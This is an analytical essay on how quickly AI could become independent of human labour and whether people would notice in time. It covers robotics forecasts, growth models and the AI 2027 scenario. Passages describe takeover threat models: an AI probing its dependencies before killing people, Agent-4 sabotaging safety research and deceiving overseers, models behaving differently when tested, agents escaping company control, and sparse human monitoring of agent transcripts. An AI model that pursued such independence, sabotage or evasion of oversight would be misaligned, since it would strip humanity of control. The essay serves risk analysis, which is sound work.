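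The empty world has some advantages for learning. The AI would have no competitors, and it could tolerate a success rate that would bankrupt a company. If only 5% of its chips worked, it would need 18 times as many wafers per working chip as a fab where 90% did, but it might still make enough to replace its losses. It could also take apart spare machines to see how they worked, although each one it ruined would leave one fewer to practise on.

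Some mistakes would be much harder to recover from, such as a fire in the warehouse where the AI kept its reserve of chips. The AI would also have little evidence about its own abilities before it had to rely on them. Today's most automated factories don't show whether an AI could keep its industry running for a century without suppliers. Metzger cites a Japanese factory in which robots build other robots and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days, but people can still repair the factory, bring it materials and take away its products.

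An AI could find out what it still needed from humans by cutting a group of factories off from all human help and seeing what ran out. This would be a much better test than counting the tasks robots can do, because people often discover a dependence only when deliveries stop. But it would be expensive and hard to explain to the factories' owners. A cautious AI would want to run such a test before it killed anyone, while a reckless or desperate one might not.

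### Growing machines instead of building them

An AI might avoid the chip industry by inventing a better technology. Living cells make complete copies of themselves from common materials, without mines or factories. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run on microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Byrnes argues that because brains grow from food and oxygen, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers, perhaps in vats that robots look after.

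Others want to build with individual molecules. Freitas and Merkle discuss a design for a tiny mechanical arm made of about 4 million atoms. If it could place a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass of material in about four seconds, compared with 24 days for their chip-making machine. But nobody has built the arm, and this estimate doesn't include the work of inventing it or supplying it with the right molecules.

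Critics doubt such machines would be as powerful as advocates hope. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that living cells are already nearly as energy-efficient as tiny robots can be. If so, an AI couldn't design machines that do everything cells do with a small fraction of the energy. But it might not have to, since machines only as good as bacteria could still copy themselves without human help. A more basic problem is that bacteria don't run AI. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that AI can't move its computations into living tissue, but Byrnes thinks this might be possible.

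Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how long such an invention would take. Cotra finds it hard to assign a very low probability to a superintelligent AI developing tiny self-copying machines, possibly before ordinary robots could replace people. Lee thinks that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. In Cotra's scenario, AIs in a data centre direct people and robots who do the laboratory work, so the AIs would still depend on people while inventing the machines to replace them. Byrnes's opponent thought that even a superintelligence would need at least a year of real-world experiments, because it couldn't work everything out by thinking.

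## How fast could machines replace the human labour AI depends on?

Replacing the human labour AI depends on would probably take years rather than months, even if AI could already do every job, because the robots and factories would still have to be built. Forecasters disagree much more about when AI will be able to do every job. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is 50 years. They disagree mostly about robots, and about how long it will take to go from machines doing most of the work to machines doing all of it.

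### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way to fully automating a sector. Machines reach adequacy when they can just barely produce something without people. They reach parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. They reach supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

Suppose a sector produces 100 units when people and machines work together. The farming figures below follow Cotra's example, and the others are invented.

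| Stage | Output without the machines | Output without the people |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | Under 10 | 0 |
| Just past adequacy | 10 | 1 |
| Just past parity | 10 | 12 |
| Just past supremacy | 10 | 102 |

At parity, people would still do many important tasks better than machines, so removing them would be a major loss. In chess, machines are well past supremacy. A person who teams up with a chess program can draw against another program only by playing every move their own program chooses.

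Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to the AI production stack, and thinks research will reach them first. In 2026, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it was already there, but her best guess was that AI agents left to do all the research would get stuck within weeks. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be quick because at parity the AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

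Production takes longer because AI would have to master mining, electrical engineering, chipmaking and much else. Cotra expects the AIs from the research phase to learn such skills from a tiny fraction of the data today's systems need. After that, reaching the production milestones would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

Production adequacy is roughly when AI becomes self-sufficient. If the research milestones take about five years and AI is self-sufficient within ten, the physical phase would last up to five years. For much of that time, AI would be better than people at research but still unable to survive without them. By the time of production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and Cotra thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to.

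Adequacy, the point at which AIs could barely manage the work without humans, would be hard to observe because, as Cotra points out, nobody would hand research over to AIs at that stage. Likewise, the owner of a chip factory that could make 1 chip without its workers and 100 with them would keep the workers.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI might be self-sufficient within five years. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee put the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never does at 10–20%.

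Lee's forecast draws on his experience of writing about simpler robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mix of repairs, reliability and thin profit margins. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

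He expects humanoid robots to be harder still. He thinks it would take 10–20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots in use.

Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their brains. If so, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier, the interviewer, mentioned another argument, that robots lack the sensors needed even to record what hands feel, so developers can't collect the data to train robots. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars do with radar.

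Clumsy hands may be good enough for a lot of work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though existing machines might first need bigger knobs.

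Repairs are a more stubborn problem, because making robots more intelligent doesn't make their joints wear out more slowly. Suppose 100 million robots each break down once a week, and each repair takes a technician four hours. The repairs would require 10 million full-time technicians. If the robots broke down once a year, 200,000 would be enough. Robots could do the repairs too, but only if they could handle every kind of fault, including their own. The owners of Binder's remote-controlled arms accept the expense because a person couldn't do the job safely, so the arms don't resolve this objection.

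Lee also doubts that companies will want to automate the last few per cent of a job. A robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do 90% of the task if a person sets a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs this way, hire people for the rest, and expand that arrangement. The profit motive may therefore be slow to make AI self-sufficient, because a robot with a human helper may be the cheapest option for a long time.

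In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects faster adoption in the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She argues that the industry likes new technology and faces fewer rules than most because it sells little directly to the public. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that automated too slowly. Cotra expects earlier AI systems to be running much of the stack by then, which would speed up the installation of their successors. The industry also has a shortage as a reason to adopt AI quickly, because TSMC isn't adding capacity fast enough to meet the demand she expects.

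Lee and Cotra agree on some of the evidence that would change their minds. Both want to watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are, and Lee would also watch their cost and ease of repair. He regards humanoids as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, he will take that as a sign that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation that spreads through the stack.

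### Robots in 2026

On this evidence, the number of robots has moved in Cotra's favour. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Every count for the first half of 2026 is higher, although the counts differ by a factor of two. The first, second and fourth figures below come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the third from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and the last from *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

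| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | China only |

The two highest figures come from Chinese industry groups, which have an interest in reporting high numbers. But even Counterpoint found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year, and IDC found that they had more than quintupled. Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026). Goldman Sachs predicted in January 2024 that companies would ship 1.4 million a year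 by 2035, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). If companies now ship 50,000 a year, reaching 1.4 million by then would require growth of only about 45% a year.

Cotra asked Lee whether one should extrapolate the trend if production of good robots were doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. At that pace, output would take about 17 years to grow from 1,000 to 100 million a year. But if today's humanoids count as the start of the trend, output is already about 50,000 a year and has recently doubled every six months. If that rate continued, output would reach 100 million a year in under six years. The timeline therefore depends largely on whether today's robots are early versions of the ones AI would need or a different and much less useful product.

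In April 2026, Denain and Rivière thought most humanoid robots couldn't do much useful work. Buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing, so the six-month doubling time of humanoid output was probably a poor guide to future growth. Four-legged robots had a steadier market in inspection and security, and their output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was doubling only about every eight years.

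*Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that industrial use of humanoids has grown since then. How much real work they do is less clear. The Chinese industry report that Tao and Zhang describe says they have moved past small trials into routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that manufacturers are using them on trial factory lines. At a conference in Beijing that month, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt and showed how they would inspect a power facility. Such a demonstration can show that a robot can do a task, but not how often it would need human help during a year of night shifts. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, humanoids still need sustained uptime, lower costs, better dexterity and enough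 safety to work without fences before they can succeed commercially.

The AI that controls robots is improving quickly. Binder writes that large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. They make the high-level decisions about what to do next. Developers train AI to control the movements themselves using recordings of people operating robots remotely. The resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, which supports Cotra's view that better AI can get more out of the same hardware.

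Prices are likely to fall as well. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 when companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings would then bring the cost to about $11,000. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

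### How quickly could people build the robots?

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that money is not a constraint and that ordinary people run the factories.

Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if everything goes well, and usually more than two years in the West. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which can take six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, so automation would at first create many jobs for people.

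Most components wouldn't limit production of humanoid robots, because phone and car makers already buy them in enormous numbers. The tightest limit comes from reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid uses six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Suppliers could expand, since reducers are much easier to make than chips, but designs with more dexterous hands could need three times as many.

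Wars show how fast manufacturers can expand when they have to. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it mobilised. The United States also built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, but this took four years.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. More than 15 million would require unusual luck.

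As a rough calculation, suppose AI depends on 40 million workers, within Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and factories make 2 million humanoid robots in 2031 and double their output every year. They will have made 14 million by the end of 2033 and 62 million by the end of 2035. If a robot that works around the clock replaces four people on 40-hour weeks, AI needs 10 million robots and has them in 2033. If each robot replaces only one person, AI has enough in 2035. The change would therefore take about six to eight years from when robots became good enough. This estimate ignores robots that wear out and assumes that AI companies could get all of them, although every other industry would want them too.

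### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Robots could also help build robots, a possibility that Denain and Rivière mostly leave aside. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this process would start after AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and would at first be slower than the improvement in AI. In its account, AI would begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. AI would need human labour as much as ever during this stage. Robots would then replace these workers, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year.

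Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, has calculated the speed of the robot phase in more detail. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, which are US government records of what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity that smelters might use to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

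Binder uses these data to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy has two industries, machines and steel. Making $100 of machines a year takes $100 of machine tools and $30 of steel, and making that steel takes $60 of equipment. The economy then has $160 of capital and adds $100 to it each year, so it grows at a rate of 100/160, or about 0.63 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 1.1 years.

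With hundreds of industries, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. The Von Neumann rate is the *g* at which all industries can grow together with no output left over.

Binder used 2017 tables covering about 400 industries. He started with free labour and then added costs one at a time. The results table shows how long the economy would take to double if factories kept today's hours, and how long it would take if they ran around the clock except for maintenance.

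| What the model includes | Doubling time, today's hours | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 years | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3 years | 2.2 years |

Replacing the workers makes little difference because robots would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour, day and night, earns back its cost in about six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years at today's hours. But the estimate Binder uses for the computing power needed to match a human brain has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000, so the true cost could be off by much more than a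 factor of ten.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The American economy would first have to change what it makes. Machinery is about 1% of its output today and would be 17% if the economy were arranged to grow as fast as possible. Binder finds that if AI could do all human work today, electricity generation would take roughly four to five years to double and about two more to double again. Generation would grow slowly because power plants need a lot of capital and the industry is already large, which leaves less room to redirect spending towards it.

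A simple formula shows what determines the wait. Suppose the existing economy produces 1 unit a year and invests a share *s* of it in a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. Its capital *K* increases by *gK* + *s* a year. Starting from nothing, it reaches

*K* = (*s*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

after *t* years. Let *k* be the capital needed to produce one unit a year. The automated sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, when *K* equals *k*. Solving for *t* gives

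*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

About 13% of American output now goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital, which is a rough upper limit for *s*. American capital is worth very roughly three years of output, so *k* is about 3.

| Share of output invested | Years until output doubles if *g* = 0.3 | Years until output doubles if *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 15 | 8.7 |
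| 0.1% | 23 | 12.5 |

The growth rate *g* affects the wait much more than investment does. Halving *g* lengthens the wait by about half or more, whereas cutting investment by a factor of 130 less than triples it when *g* is 0.6. To delay the transition by limiting investment, a government would have to keep investment extremely low everywhere.

### What the growth models leave out

Binder's model assumes that AI can already do all the work and estimates how quickly an automated economy would grow. It doesn't give a date for when people would stop being necessary. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show explosive growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

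AI could stop depending on human labour well before output doubled. In the formula, with 13% invested and *g* at 0.6, the automated sector reaches 1% of the size of the old economy in under three months. Real factories take longer to build, so about a year is more realistic. A sector of that size might already be able to keep AI running, if a small industry is enough to do so and the sector covers every necessary process.

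Chipmaking could be the exception. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a version of Binder's first post, noted that many people expect slow growth in chip production to hold everything back. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a modest share of the economy's physical capital, and that an economy could make up for long delays by building more capacity. That is a good answer if the obstacle is money or equipment. But the tables record what chipmakers buy, so they don't list the experience of TSMC's engineers as a separate item, and the model assumes that AI has this know-how.

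Most economists, including Moll and Imas, expect much slower growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* questions the models behind the most extreme forecasts, although it expects AI to speed up science and technology greatly. Sceptics argue that people will still want some services from other people, that new ideas get harder to find, and that regulation and slow adoption will hold AI back. Binder answers that an economy can build more factories without new ideas or automated babysitters, and that slow adoption would only postpone the growth. He thinks countries could forbid it but would struggle to hold out while others got rich. His case is persuasive about what machines could do after full automation, but much of the economists' case is about whether and when that will happen.

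Machines might also be unable to do some jobs. Binder says this needn't stop growth, because people who lost their other work could do those jobs. If machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining one, and output can grow 20-fold before workers run short. This is a good argument about growth, but it means that an AI-run economy could be 20 times the size of today's and still halt if people stopped working. Binder expects AI to automate the last tasks by then, but Lee doubts this.

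### How gradual would the transition be?

The answer depends on which abilities AI gains first.

| Assumption | How long the physical transition takes | What happens to AI's need for people |
|---|---|---|
| Robots improve slowly and companies keep human helpers (Lee) | Decades | Falls slowly, with a long tail of essential jobs |
| Robots suddenly become capable, and people build them (Denain and Rivière's production figures) | Roughly six to eight years | Falls as robots arrive, after rising a little at first |
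| AI can already do all physical and mental work (Binder) | A few years at most | Could end before the economy has doubled |
| AI masters research first, then physical work (Cotra) | Up to about five years after the research phase | Changes little at first, then falls quickly |

Tiny self-copying machines might not need factories, so they could make the transition faster than all of these estimates. Otherwise, even the fast cases involve years of building new factories, power plants and tens of millions of robots. This supports the hopeful argument's claim that the physical transition would be gradual. It gives less support to the idea that AI would still be weak during the transition, because in Cotra's sequence most of the building comes after AI has surpassed people at research.

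The number of people AI needs could also fall smoothly without observers being able to predict when it would reach zero. Suppose AI needs 40 million people and the number halves every year. After four years it needs 2.5 million, after ten about 39,000, and after fifteen about 1,200. If any of those 1,200 people did a job that no machine could do, production would still stop without them. Automating a single job could then make AI self-sufficient after fifteen years of steady decline in the number of people it needed.

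## Would people notice, and act, as AI came to need them less?

People would almost certainly notice the new factories, power plants and robots. It is less certain that they would realise AI was coming to need them less, or that they would act in time. Premise 6 of the hopeful argument, that people would see the change coming in time to respond, requires all three.

### What outsiders can see

The physical side of AI is hard to hide. Fortune (2026) reports that companies have announced or begun building more than 3,400 data centres in the United States. It also cites a Goldman Sachs analysis projecting that data centres will need 72 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2030, about the output of 72 large nuclear plants. Neighbours see the cranes, and grid operators have to connect the buildings. Heninger argued similarly, in a post for AI Impacts, that it would be easier to catch an AI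 making chips than lying about its goals.

But for now, all this building takes more workers. CSIS's *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* estimates that the country's AI build-out will need 140,000 electricians, welders and other tradespeople by 2030. Judged by its building sites, AI would seem to be growing more dependent on people.

Researchers and governments also tend to study these jobs because they worry about having too few workers. For example, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) warn in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that chip factories can't operate at scale without a steady supply of people with specialised skills. If a shortage of technicians ended because machines could do their jobs, people might read the figures as good news.

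Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how these companies are passing AI research to AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering at Anthropic. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

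People check very little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

People still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Anthropic estimates that agents led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company also reports that its model Claude spends about 80% of session time waiting for human input. Removing those waits could make the work five times faster if nothing else slowed it down, which gives the company a strong reason to involve people less.

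The public knows these figures only because the companies chose to publish them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies publish them sporadically, and each uses its own measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that none of the measures it reviews shows how well staff understand the research, and that the companies haven't proposed any level at which the measures would trigger limits.

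An AI's goals are even harder to observe. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour, so even a developer that looks for misaligned goals may not find them.

### When would people know that AI could manage alone?

Cotra points out that AI could become barely able to do a sector's work without humans, and do so without anyone noticing. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that this might already be true of AI research. Perhaps tens of thousands of today's agents, writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code", would make slight progress on their own over several years. To find out, a company would have to send its researchers home for years, and no company has a reason to do that.

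Cotra expects an ambiguous period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last workers are, and records of their work might not resolve that uncertainty. Suppose the last 40 workers at an automated power station step in 200 times a month. Pressing a button to save ten minutes and preventing a week-long shutdown might each appear in the log as a single intervention. To learn which interventions were essential, the owner would have to stop them all and risk a blackout.

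In her conversation with Lee, Cotra says she wants to track how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. That number would depend on how long the AIs had to keep running. In spring 2020, for example, New York's electricity grid operator had some control-room staff live at work so that they wouldn't catch Covid. The operator could name the few dozen people it most needed for the next few weeks. A list for the next ten years would also have to include the people who train new staff, make spare parts and build power stations.

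The answer would also depend on who died. Suppose the stack relies on 1,000 rare skills, and only ten people have each skill. If everyone on Earth independently has a 50% chance of dying, any particular skill has about a one in 1,000 chance of disappearing, but the chance that at least one disappears is 62%. AI might therefore be able to do without billions of people if it could choose which ones, but still fail if it lost half of humanity at random.

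Nobody seems to publish such a count. The closest thing is probably Globaia's map, which divides the AI supply chain into 109 critical stages in 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. A researcher could start with these stages and work out how many people each one needs.

Cotra also wants to know how automated TSMC and the power industry already are, and how quickly robotic hands are improving. She asks whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the main obstacle is cost, which often falls quickly as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, progress would depend on a discovery, and it would be much harder to predict when such a hand would arrive.

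In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures for tracking the automation of AI research. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. This gap can grow even if people check more work than before. For example, if agents go from running 100 experiments a week to 1,000, and people go from checking 50 to checking 100, the number left unchecked rises from 50 to 900. The paper suggests that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, while outsiders estimate others, such as the number of researchers, from public sources.

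| Indicator | Who can see it now | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power plants under construction | Almost anyone | Whether machines could run them alone |
| Number of robots, and how often they need repairs | Analysts estimate the number, but mostly makers and owners know about repairs | Whether robots could do the repairs |
| Number of people the AI stack can't do without | Probably nobody | Jobs that nobody realised were essential |
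| Share of AI research that agents lead | AI companies, which publish some figures | Whether staff understand the results |

People might also notice an AI trying to become independent. Cotra points out that a model attempting a takeover today would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. This would work best against an AI acting without permission, and would be less useful if people were already asking AI to build robots and run factories.

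### Building independence in plain sight

In AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, people notice almost everything except the AI's goals.

In September 2027, researchers at a fictional American company find signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as though it had been sabotaging the work. A whistleblower leaks their memo about the evidence in October. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

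Agent-4 then designs a successor that shares its aims and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. "AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point, AI hasn't yet built the robot economy that would let it manage without people.

In the scenario, the United States and China open special economic zones in 2028 to build weapons and robots faster. Many well-paid workers arrive, and the AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. People realise in 2029 that they are obsolete, but they trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal, until it kills them in mid-2030.

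Cotra has cited AI 2027 as an example of an AI that gets people to build what it needs in secret. In the scenario, though, the factories are built openly, and the AI hides only what it intends to do with them. According to AI 2027's summary, the AI can easily arrange wide deployment because that is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

The scenario also has an ending in which the company slows down and people stay in control. Neither ending is evidence of what will happen, but the story shows how premise 6 could fail even if AI's independence takes years and everyone can watch. The best time to act is autumn 2027, when the warning signs are ambiguous and the robot factories don't exist yet, and people have already lost control by the time they can see that AI no longer needs them.

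In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates don't allow for governments slowing it down.

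Their biggest error was in predicting public attention. The survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. They thought AI had nevertheless become much more prominent, and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

### Does alarm lead to action?

Christiano wrote in 2018 that everyone would probably already be alarmed when incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied in a published discussion with Christiano in 2021 that people might be alarmed in the way they were about Covid. He wrote that rich countries had stopped scrambling to build vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses, and that the American drug regulator was still working at a leisurely pace. He suggested that Christiano was imagining an unreal world in which lots of people behaved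 like effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible.

Covid gives some support both to the view that people would act and to the view that they would act late. In spring 2020, governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and companies developed vaccines in less than a year. But many governments had watched the disease spread abroad for weeks before they took strong measures. Countries that locked down late could still slow the disease, but if a country waited to switch off a misaligned AI, the AI might by then be able to prevent it.

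Yudkowsky also argued that the world's reactions can be abrupt. A much smaller attack before those of 11 September 2001 wouldn't have brought a proportionally smaller version of the same response. Likewise, ten AI accidents might lead to ten investigations and no new laws, while a slightly worse one might lead to a ban. We therefore can't assume that precautions would increase gradually if the danger did.

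People had plenty to react to in 2026. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe a first series of real incidents in which AI companies partly lost control of agents they were using internally. The incidents involved all the leading companies, and some agents tried to hack government websites or other businesses.

Politicians heard about the danger directly. OpenAI's chief executive told the UN Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening". According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The project had published proposals that summer for regulating the pace of AI development.

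Still, companies have kept handing research to AI. Existing and proposed laws call for some safety reports, but Pistillo and colleagues say policymakers are still "flying blind" about how much research has been handed over. They want an American government standards centre to set up a task force to decide what companies must disclose. This would be a modest step, because it would tell governments how much of the research AI was doing without limiting it. Others have proposed stronger measures, such as emergency orders, but Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments need this information before they can act on those proposals.

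People may not have long to notice and act. According to the paper, AI companies expect agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. If a government began work on a law in November 2026 and took two years to pass and enforce it, the law might come too late to affect this.

So far, 2026 fits Christiano's prediction about alarm fairly well, at least among experts. It fits Yudkowsky's prediction about how people would respond to that alarm even better. But one year is a short time in politics, and AI hasn't yet done nearly as much damage as Covid did. A worse accident could still change what governments are willing to do.

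Governments could save time by deciding in advance what would trigger a response. For example, a law could require that once AI agents led half of a company's research, the company pause further automation until it showed that its staff understood the work. People would then have to agree only that the share had reached half, without settling how dangerous that was. The company would have a reason to understate the share, so someone independent would have to check it.

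### Seeing it and being unable to stop it

People might recognise what was happening, want to stop it and still fail. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any jump in AI capability or any AI plotting against them.

Their argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate. In their view, a government that lives on AI profits would be like one that lives on oil revenue, which can listen less to its citizens because it doesn't rely on taxing them.

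If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20% from taxes on AI companies, a general strike would threaten most of its income. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would threaten only a fifth. This is a serious problem for premise 6, because the loss of dependence that people are supposed to notice would also weaken their means of responding.

Competition would discourage companies and countries from limiting their use of AI. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a country might fear falling behind rivals that automated their armies. Businesses could also spend some of their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, which would make it harder for voters to restrict them.

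Some remedies could weaken people's position. If AI put most people out of work, a government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. People would have money to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

The change might also be pleasant for a while. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a fast-growing economy in which people become richer but make fewer of the important decisions. Ordinary economic statistics would look excellent, so they want to measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They think that people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

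Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In them, each problem always worsens the next, whereas real people who feel threatened organise and fight back. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology. Customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of extremely powerful AI could similarly cause abrupt social upheaval before such AI exists.

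Resistance seems likely, and it sometimes works. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won limits on automation. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, also saw what was happening and began breaking machines in 1811. But Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the movement faded within a few years. Employers couldn't quickly replace the dockworkers, but they could replace many of the Luddites with machines and less skilled workers. Both cases are consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' view that people have more influence while others still need their work.

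Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which could leave people in charge in some of them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that those countries would fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies where people had the least influence. International agreements could reduce this competitive pressure, but governments would have to reach them while they could still enforce them. Even moderate public opposition could achieve more while people still run the power stations than much stronger opposition could after robots have replaced them.
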